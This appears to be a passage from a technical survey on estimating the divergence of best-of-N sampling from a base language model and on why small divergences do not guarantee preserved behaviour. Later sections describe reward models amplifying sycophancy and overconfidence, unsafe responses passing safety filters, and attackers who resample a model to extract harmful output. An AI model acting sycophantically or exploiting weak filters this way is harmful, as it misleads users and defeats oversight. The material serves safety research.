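KL(π_N ‖ π*) = KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) − E_N[r]/λ + log Z,

where E_N averages over best-of-N's responses. In the three-response example with N = 4 and λ = 1, this is 0.445 − 1.336 + 0.982 ≈ 0.092. The methods above estimate the first part, and the average score of the winners gives the second.

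The obvious estimate of Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over M base responses. Its relative standard error is √(χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)/M). In the example, 1,000 samples give a tolerable error of about 2%. In the earlier example with 1,000 coin flips, however, chi-squared is about 10¹⁷. The target returns at least 600 heads about half the time, but a million base samples would almost never contain one such response.

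Missing the high-scoring responses usually makes the estimate of Z too low, which lowers the estimated KL as well. This tends to make best-of-N look closer to its target than it is. A negative KL estimate would be a clear warning, but an estimate can be far too low and still be positive.

### Two models seen only through their text

A developer who rents access to two models may see only their responses. Estimating TV directly can then take too many samples, because there are so many possible responses. Suppose each model chooses uniformly from a list of k responses, and the two lists are either identical, so the TV is 0, or have no responses in common, so the TV is 1. With √k/10 samples from each model, the chance that any response appears more than once is at most 2%, even if the lists are identical. Without repeats, samples from the two cases look the same, so no method that treats responses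 as unrelated labels can reliably tell the cases apart.

In 2011, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant showed a stronger result, now standard in distribution testing, that estimating the TV between two unknown distributions over k outcomes to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of k/log k samples. If a response has 100 places where either of two words would do, k is about 10³⁰, and even √k/10 is about 10¹⁴ samples.

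These results assume that nothing about one response helps to predict another. Real responses share features, such as length, tone or a refusal to answer, which allow a partial measurement of the distances.

### Behaviour labels as lower bounds

Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses, so the gap for any one set is a lower bound. Suppose one policy refuses to answer in 12% of 1,000 samples and another in 5% of 1,000 samples. The estimated gap is 0.07, with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000) = 0.012. This gives an estimated lower bound on the TV of about 0.07 ± 0.024 at 95% confidence. The TV could be much larger, since the policies may also differ in ways unrelated to refusals.

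The same two rates give lower bounds on the other divergences, because reducing each response to a yes or no cannot increase those divergences. If the 5% rate belongs to the base policy, the new policy's KL from the base is at least about 0.038 and its chi-squared at least about 0.103. If the samples come from many prompts, the gap between the two rates is a lower bound on the average TV across prompts. Increases in refusals on some prompts can cancel out decreases on others, so it helps to compare the rates within groups of similar prompts.

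A developer who doesn't know which behaviour to look for can train a classifier to tell the two policies' responses apart. If the classifier is right with probability a on new responses, half from each policy, the TV is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 65% on 2,000 new responses implies a TV of at least 0.30, give or take 0.04. The responses must be new because a classifier that has memorised its training data could seem to separate two identical models perfectly.

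Checking many labels creates a similar problem. If a developer compares two identical policies on 100 unrelated behaviours that each occur half the time, using 1,000 samples from each policy, the largest gap between their measured rates will typically be about 0.06. The developer can avoid this by choosing the behaviour on one half of the data and measuring the gap on the other half.

Estimating the rate of rare failures takes far more data. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 samples is (1 − p)^1,000, which drops to 5% at p = 0.003. Seeing no failures in 1,000 samples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If those samples came from the base policy, best-of-16 could fail up to 16 times as often, or in about 4.8% of responses. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three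 million samples without a failure.

Gui and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, measuring each fine-tuned model's estimated KL from the original and its average response length. The average length nearly doubled in some models trained with standard preference methods, but their estimated KLs did not reflect the change. Gui and colleagues warn that estimating KL from a finite sample is a very high-dimensional problem, and that an optimiser penalised on the estimate may exploit its errors.

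### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Some developers train a new policy π to minimise a divergence from best-of-N, so that a single draw from π resembles a best-of-N response. The simplest method is to fine-tune on the winning responses, which minimises KL(π_N ‖ π), often called the *forward* KL, and needs no estimate of the density ratio.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* minimises the *backward* KL, KL(π ‖ π_N), instead. Without ties this equals

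KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (N − 1) E_π[log U] − log N,

so training rewards a high rank and penalises movement away from the base policy. The developer estimates ranks before training begins, and raising N requires no extra samples, though it does require more accurate ranks.

BOND, Sessa and colleagues' method, minimises a weighted sum of the two KLs, known as the *Jeffreys divergence*. Its practical version, J-BOND, imitates best-of-2 relative to a slowly moving copy of the policy. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy and two from the copy. It trains on the better of the copy's two responses, and penalises the policy's response by log 16 if that response scores below both. A response of median rank scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, equal to −log U at U = ½.

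Applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy gives best-of-4, so m perfect rounds of distillation give best-of-2^m. But errors can accumulate, because each new round of best-of-2 can double the existing error. If each round ends within a TV of δ of its own target, the final policy is within (2^m − 1)δ of best-of-2^m. With δ = 0.02, four rounds guarantee only that the policy is within 0.30 of best-of-16. *Faster WIND* (2024) relates repeated distillation to a game in which policies compete on win rate.

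BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, trains on both the best and the worst of the N candidates. Under best-of-N, the log density ratio of the best candidate exceeds that of the worst by an average of

(N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)),

which is about 18.1 for N = 8. One part of the objective pushes the model towards this gap, and the other raises the probability of the winners. The second part matters because a model can also widen the gap by making both candidates less likely, so long as the worst one loses more. Gui and colleagues found that the probability then tended to move to very long responses.

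### How well the imitations work

Sessa and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and best-of-N in both directions on a summarisation task, for N = 4, 8 and 16. Training with equal weight on the two directions reduced both KLs, whereas training on one direction alone was less effective at reducing the other. Training on forward KL alone also produced lower reward ranks. The KL estimates used only 32 base samples per prompt, so the values at N = 16 are rough.

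With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best J-BOND checkpoint scored 54.2% on GSM8K and 31.2% on GPQA, compared with 45.4% and 26.6% for the best checkpoint from ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. These scores show that J-BOND trained a better model, but not that the model matched best-of-N for any particular N.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* compares methods by their reward or win rate at a given KL from the base policy. On film reviews, models trained with its method made up half of the best trade-offs among fine-tuned models, while BoNBoN models made up 4% by win rate and 7% by average reward. Gui and colleagues had found BoNBoN well ahead of other fine-tuning methods on dialogue and summarisation, so the ranking seems to depend on the task and settings. In both papers, fine-tuning on winners alone worked poorly, and in the variational paper best-of-N sampling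 beat every model trained to imitate it.

A good trade-off between reward and KL from the base is weak evidence that a trained model closely imitates best-of-N, since different policies can have the same reward and KL. A developer can check more directly because the trained model's probabilities are available. If there are no ties, they can estimate the ranks of the model's responses, convert them into probabilities under best-of-N, and use the TV formula for known probabilities.

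### Variety and rare responses

If a model can represent best-of-N exactly and training succeeds, minimising either direction of KL leads to the same policy. Otherwise, the direction matters, because dropping an uncommon behaviour barely increases the backward KL but makes the forward KL infinite. Minimising forward KL therefore favours variety, at the risk of spreading probability over poor responses, while minimising backward KL favours safe, high-ranking responses and can eliminate uncommon ones.

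The difference is sometimes overstated, because backward KL also penalises a policy that collapses onto one kind of output. *TMPO* (2026), which concerns diffusion models, describes this collapse as unpenalised because outputs the policy never produces contribute zero, but the outputs it does produce then contribute more. If the target divides its probability equally between two kinds of output, a policy that always produces one of them has a backward KL of at least log 2 ≈ 0.693.

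Forward KL also has a practical limit, because the training data contain a finite number of winners. A kind of response that best-of-N returns once in 10,000 times has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 winners, and the model then gets no direct signal to keep producing it. Even a model that imitated best-of-N perfectly would preserve only the variety of best-of-N, not that of the base policy.

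*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that backward KL causes models to lose variety as they learn to reason. It treats forward KL as the ideal but finds it intractable for its target, so it matches probabilities within groups of sampled responses instead. Forward KL is easier to estimate when the target is best-of-N, because running best-of-N produces the samples it needs.

Forward KL can also fail badly, so it is not always the safer choice. *CRISP* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason more briefly by imitating a teacher version of itself. With backward KL, the model scored 95.7% on 500 MATH problems. With forward KL, it scored 5.7% and wrote until it reached the length limit on most problems. A symmetric mixture of the two directions remained stable, as it did in BOND. The model was not imitating best-of-N, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning on winners would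 collapse in the same way.

Sessa and colleagues did not directly measure the variety of a policy's answers in any of the main BOND experiments. They reported divergences, rewards and benchmark scores, and a policy could get high rewards and benchmark scores while giving nearly the same answer every time.

Newer work often has a more practical aim than matching the whole distribution. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live voice system that cannot use best-of-N because it would have to finish every candidate before speaking. The method uses DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates to train the model towards the kind of response best-of-N would choose, but this does not specify how often each response should appear.

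## Why a distance does not settle whether behaviour is preserved

Beirami and colleagues argue that a policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy largely keeps the base model's capabilities. They also suggest that a bound on KL could help a company's risk managers guarantee that the policy it serves stays close to a safe base policy. KL limits how much behaviour can change, but the limit is loose at the values of N developers commonly use.

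### What a small KL guarantees

Suppose a test gives every response a capability score between 0 and 1. The KL divergence of best-of-16 from the base policy is at most 1.835, so Pinsker's inequality limits the fall in the average score to 0.958. If no responses tie in reward, the exact total variation (TV) is 0.779, which still allows a model that answers 83% of questions correctly to drop to 5%. This would happen only if the reward model ranked every correct answer below every wrong one.

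Even when N is only 2 and there are no ties, Pinsker's inequality cannot rule out a fall of more than 0.05. That would require a KL of at most 0.005, and best-of-2 has a KL of 0.193.

For theoretical support, Beirami and colleagues cite *InfAlign*, in which Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) study log-linear models, where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising constant. They give a theorem that, for these models, maximising reward with a KL penalty produces the same model as training for reward and on the original fine-tuning examples at the same time. If so, the penalty has the same effect as continuing to train the model on its original task.

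However, the proof works for the opposite direction of KL from the one in the theorem. In a log-linear model, the loss on the fine-tuning examples exceeds its minimum by exactly KL(π_ref ‖ π), and the proof substitutes this for KL(π ‖ π_ref). The two penalties can produce different models. With two equally likely responses scored 0 and 1, and λ = 1, a penalty on KL(π ‖ π_ref) gives the better response a probability of 0.731, while joint training gives it 0.707. The two directions of KL differ much more for best-of-16 without ties, where KL(π_ref ‖ π_N) is 12.2 nats and KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) is 1.8 nats.

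In one sense, best-of-N preserves every capability, because it does not change the model's weights. A developer can get the base model back by turning selection off. But the behaviour that users see may change while selection is on.

### Which behaviours change

A better defence of best-of-N starts from the way it reweights responses. Without ties, the density ratio N U^(N−1) depends only on a response's reward rank U. Let g(y) be 1 if response y shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The behaviour's rate under best-of-N is the base-policy average of g times the density ratio. Since the ratio averages 1,

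E_N[g] − E_ref[g] = N Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1)).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. When scores tie, the formula must use the actual density ratio instead of N U^(N−1).

A behaviour that is independent of reward rank keeps its base rate at every N. For example, if a model uses British spelling in 30% of its responses and spelling is independent of reward, best-of-1,000 also uses it in 30%, even though its total variation distance from the base model is 0.992.

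The covariance also shows what the distance leaves out. The standard deviation of the density ratio is √χ², so for a behaviour with base rate p,

change in rate = ρ × √(χ² × p(1 − p)),

where ρ is the correlation between the behaviour and the density ratio. Chi-squared sets the scale of the possible change. The correlation determines its direction and how much of that scale it uses, and no distance from the base policy reveals the correlation.

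The table shows four behaviours that each occur in 5% of base responses. In every case N is 16, TV is 0.779 and chi-squared is 7.26.

| Where the behaviour occurs in the reward ranking | Rate under best-of-16 | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the top 5% | 56.0% | 0.87 |
| Evenly over the top half | 10.0% | 0.09 |
| Evenly over all ranks | 5.0% | 0 |
| Fills the bottom 5% | almost 0 | −0.09 |

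A behaviour's rate can also rise and then fall as N grows. If the behaviour fills the ranks between 0.85 and 0.90, its rate is 0.9^N − 0.85^N, which is 5% at N = 1, 15.8% at N = 8, 11.1% at N = 16 and 0.1% at N = 64. Testing at one value of N may therefore give a misleading picture of the rate at another.

If the reward were reversed, so that the system returned the lowest-scoring of 16 candidates, a response of rank U would have the density ratio 16(1 − U)^15. Because 1 − U is uniform whenever U is, every f-divergence from the base policy would be the same as for best-of-16. A system that selects the safest candidate and one that selects the most dangerous are therefore equally far from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-N with an adversarial reward is an effective way to make a model produce harmful output.

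### Evidence from sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward predicts the direction of change, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

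They then ran best-of-N on a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and fell on those where it had favoured correction. Both groups had the same number of candidates, so the KL formula would have given them the same value.

The instructions may have changed the responses' tone as well as their content, and the researchers warn that some of the score gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging style. That makes the 30–40% figure uncertain. This is less of a problem for the best-of-N result, because that test used responses from a model without those instructions.

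Best-of-N sampling can make a trait more common even if nobody wants it and it is only weakly linked to quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained models to show a trait that tended to accompany better answers. Going from one candidate to 16 raised the trait's rate from 11.0% to 33.2% when the link was weak, but did not raise it when the link was negligible.

A developer who can name an unwanted behaviour can constrain it directly. Shapira and colleagues start from the tilted policy and find the closest policy, in KL, that shows the behaviour no more often than the base policy does. The solution subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every response with the behaviour. The penalty is λ log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) under the base policy for responses with and without the behaviour, respectively.

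In the three-response example with λ = 1, suppose response C is the sycophantic one. Then m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 2.15 and the penalty is 1.24. The corrected policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.140, 0.760 and 0.100, which restores C to its base rate. The expected reward falls from 1.16 to 0.96. The method needs a reliable detector for the behaviour, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy optimised against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

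### The same KL with different behaviour

Beirami and colleagues use the three-response example to compare best-of-N with the policies that have the highest win rate for their KL. These are tilted policies whose reward is each response's chance of beating a base-policy response, which is 0.15 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.95 for C. (The paper prints 0.30 and 0.75 for A and B, but its own definition gives the lower values.) The two curves of win rate against KL almost coincided, but the policies' distributions could be very different.

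The table compares policies with the same KL as best-of-4. The last policy makes A more common and reduces B and C by the same proportion.

| | A | B | C | KL from the base | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 0.445 | 0.717 |
| Highest win rate | 0.041 | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| Mostly A | 0.758 | 0.207 | 0.035 | 0.445 | 0.271 |

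Best-of-4 and the policy with the highest win rate differ by less than 0.01 in win rate, but the TV between them is 0.096. Response A is five times as common under one as under the other. If A were a request for clarification that the reward model undervalued, users would notice the difference in how often it appeared. The policy that mostly returns A shows that KL means little without the win rate.

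### Rare failures

If the base policy produces a particular dangerous response once in a million times, best-of-100 can raise this to at most one in 10,000, because best-of-N multiplies any response's probability by at most N. A policy that copies the base 99% of the time and returns the dangerous response the other 1% produces it at least 100 times as often as best-of-100 does.

| | Best-of-100 | Base with 1% failures added |
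|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.945 | 0.010 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 3.615 | 0.082 |
| Chi-squared | 49.3 | 100 |
| Maximum density ratio | 100 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | at most 0.01% | 1% |

The second policy is much closer to the base in total variation and KL divergence, even though it fails at least 100 times as often. It is farther from the base in chi-squared divergence and maximum density ratio, which is consistent with its higher failure rate.

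A failure rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high. Balashankar and colleagues discuss attackers who draw many responses from a model and keep the least safe. With 1,000 attempts, such an attacker would get at least one dangerous response 9.5% of the time from best-of-100 in the worst case, compared with 0.1% of the time from the base policy.

### Safety filters

Best-of-N sampling can return unsafe responses even when a safety filter screens the candidates first. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that removes every candidate a learned safety model rejects and returns the highest-scoring one that remains. The safety model sometimes accepts an unsafe response. If the reward model scores such responses highly, a larger N gives the system more chances to select one.

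In the simplest case, a safe response and an unsafe one both pass the filter, and the unsafe one scores higher. If the unsafe response has probability ε, the system returns it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. At ε = 0.01, this is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. The filter's average error can still be very small, because a response that occurs only 1% of the time contributes little to the average.

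More generally, the effect on safety depends on whether high scores are more common among the safe or the unsafe responses that pass the filter. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues separated the probability that an unsafe response passes the filter from the probability that it then outranks every safe candidate. The second probability grew with N and drove the increase in unsafe output.

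Limiting the distance helps up to a point. Let κ be the fraction of unsafe responses among base-policy responses that pass the filter. Wachi and colleagues show that for any policy π restricted to passing responses,

|unsafe rate − κ| ≤ √(χ² × κ(1 − κ)),

where chi-squared is the divergence of π from the filtered base policy. The bound is the covariance formula with the largest possible correlation. With κ = 1% and a chi-squared of 0.5, the unsafe rate is at most 8.0%, and it does not grow with N. To enforce such a limit, they apply the chi-squared penalty of inference-time pessimism to the candidates that pass.

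A policy close to the filtered policy also makes similar mistakes. At distance zero, it returns unsafe responses at the same rate, κ. If the reward model correctly ranks all unsafe responses below all safe ones, best-of-100 almost eliminates the unsafe ones. In the penalised method of Wachi and colleagues, a penalty strong enough to guarantee a chi-squared of at most 0.5 keeps every density ratio above one half, so at least half of the unsafe responses remain. They accordingly say that the method isn't safer for every reward model.

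Changing the score may do more for safety than changing N. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts a penalty for estimated harm from the reward before selecting a response. On 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, best-of-N with a calibrated penalty achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods tested on a Llama model. Two scoring models served as judges for that result. When GPT was the judge, the fine-tuned models did better than the inference-time methods. For a given N without ties, the distance from the base policy does not depend on the penalty.

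### Wording and variety

A distance between two policies' distributions over whole responses treats every difference in text alike. A policy that adds "I hope this helps" to every response has a TV of 1 from a base policy that never writes those words, and its KL from the base is infinite, even though the advice is the same. Deleting "not" from a warning in 1% of responses can reverse the warning's meaning, but gives a TV of only about 0.01.

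Selection can add distance of this harmless kind, as in the earlier example where alphabetical tie-breaking added 3.6 nats to best-of-1,000 without improving accuracy. Slight preferences among phrasings of the same answer can have the same effect. A developer can get a more useful distance by grouping responses by meaning, though how useful it is depends on how well the responses are grouped.

How selection affects variety depends on which responses were common to begin with. If the base policy chooses evenly among a very large number of responses, selection lowers its entropy, a standard measure of variety, by exactly the KL divergence. Best-of-16 is then about as varied as an even choice among one sixth as many responses, and best-of-2 among about four fifths as many. Selection can also increase variety by favouring an unusual response. If a model gives a mediocre answer 90% of the time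 and an excellent one 10% of the time, best-of-4 gives the mediocre answer 66% of the time and the excellent one 34%, which nearly doubles the entropy.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) measured variety across a whole set of prompts using the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The researchers compared single responses with best-of-2 on Llama-3.1-8B under two watermarking schemes, which hide a statistical signature in generated text. With best-of-2, the ratio rose from 0.1000 to 0.1034 under one scheme and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 under the other.

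This is reassuring about vocabulary, but best-of-2 is a mild test. The type-token ratio also tends to be higher for shorter texts, so a change in length could explain some of the rise. And the ratio can stay high if a model gives different answers to different prompts but nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. The paper separates these two kinds of variety and measures only the one across prompts.

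### Confidence and accuracy

The covariance formula also applies to numerical properties, such as how confident a response sounds. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some question, whatever confidence it states, and its stated confidence is uniform between 40% and 80%. Its average stated confidence then matches its accuracy. If the reward model prefers confident answers, best-of-16 raises the average stated confidence to 77.6% while accuracy stays at 60%, so a user who relies on the stated confidence is worse off.

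*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that best-of-N can worsen calibration even when the verifier ranking the responses makes no errors. The paper considers a task where the model's true chance of success is below the confidence it needs to proceed, so any response that states enough confidence to proceed is overconfident. Under the theorem's conditions, selection widens the gap between stated confidence and actual success among those responses. The paper also describes a wider trade-off between calibration and other goals, which no choice of N or selection rule avoids. These results are theoretical, and the size of the effect in deployed models is an open question.

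Best-of-N sampling can raise or lower accuracy. Schweisthal and colleagues tested rules for choosing N, up to 256, with three base models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They repeated the choice 100 times and counted how often the chosen N gave lower accuracy than a single response. With the Skywork reward model, this never happened. With the OASST reward model, it happened under some rules, and a more cautious rule reduced the losses but did not eliminate them for the Llama and Qwen models. Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall as N increased, while the proxy reward stayed high.

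### Averages over prompts

Papers usually report a distance averaged over prompts, which can hide a serious change on one of them. Suppose a new policy matches the base on 999 prompts out of 1,000. On the remaining prompt, it always gives a dangerous answer that the base gives once in 1,000 samples. The average TV is about 0.001 and the average KL is about 0.007, but an attacker can choose to send that one prompt.

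Best-of-N cannot concentrate its distance in this way, because the formulas limit the distance on every prompt. But its effects on behaviour can still cancel out across prompts. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time on every prompt. The reward model ranks all agreeing responses above the rest on 40% of prompts and below the rest on the other 60%. Best-of-16 then agrees almost always on the first group and almost never on the second. Average agreement falls from 50% to 40%, which looks like an improvement, but users in the first group are now almost never corrected.

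### Selection over many rounds

A conversation or an agent's task may involve a separate selection at each step. If users respond to a given history in the same way under both policies, the KL between the distributions over whole conversations is the sum of the average KLs at each turn. Ten turns of best-of-4 without ties therefore give 6.36 nats. The TV over a whole conversation is at most the sum of the TVs at each turn, so if each turn has a TV of at most 0.01, whatever came before, 50 turns have a TV of at most 0.5. Multiplying the chances of agreement at each turn lowers this bound to 0.395.

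The maximum density ratio multiplies across steps, so repeated selection weakens the protection against rare harms. Suppose an agent causes damage only if it makes one particular choice at each of ten steps, and the base policy makes that choice a quarter of the time. The base probability of damage is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the system generates four complete attempts and picks one, the probability can rise to at most four in a million. If it instead runs best-of-4 at every step and the reward model always scores the bad choice highest, the agent makes that choice with probability 68.4% at each step and 2.2% at all ten. Wachi and colleagues exclude stepwise selection from their theorems, which assume independent, complete attempts.

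In repeated retraining, each new policy becomes the base for the next. By the triangle inequality, the TV from the original policy is at most the sum of the TVs between successive policies. KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the total can exceed the sum. Without ties, best-of-2 has a KL of 0.193 from its base. If each of four rounds perfectly imitates best-of-2 from the previous policy, the KLs of the rounds add up to 0.773, but the final policy is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original, which has a KL of 1.835. A developer who compares each new model only with the previous one would therefore underestimate the drift.

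### When the standard of comparison is wrong

A distance only compares a policy with a reference policy, which may itself behave badly. Best-of-1 is at distance zero from the base policy and keeps all its faults. If the base policy agrees with a false claim in 30% of its responses, removing the fault completely requires a TV of at least 0.30 and a KL of at least 0.357. A developer who limits TV to 0.10 would keep the fault in at least 20% of responses.

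The same applies to a target policy. If the target gives harmful advice 20% of the time, a sampler within a TV of 0.01 of it does so at least 19% of the time. Beirami and colleagues explicitly assume in their safety argument that the risk managers start from a reference policy that is already safe. Someone has to establish that the policy is safe by examining its outputs.
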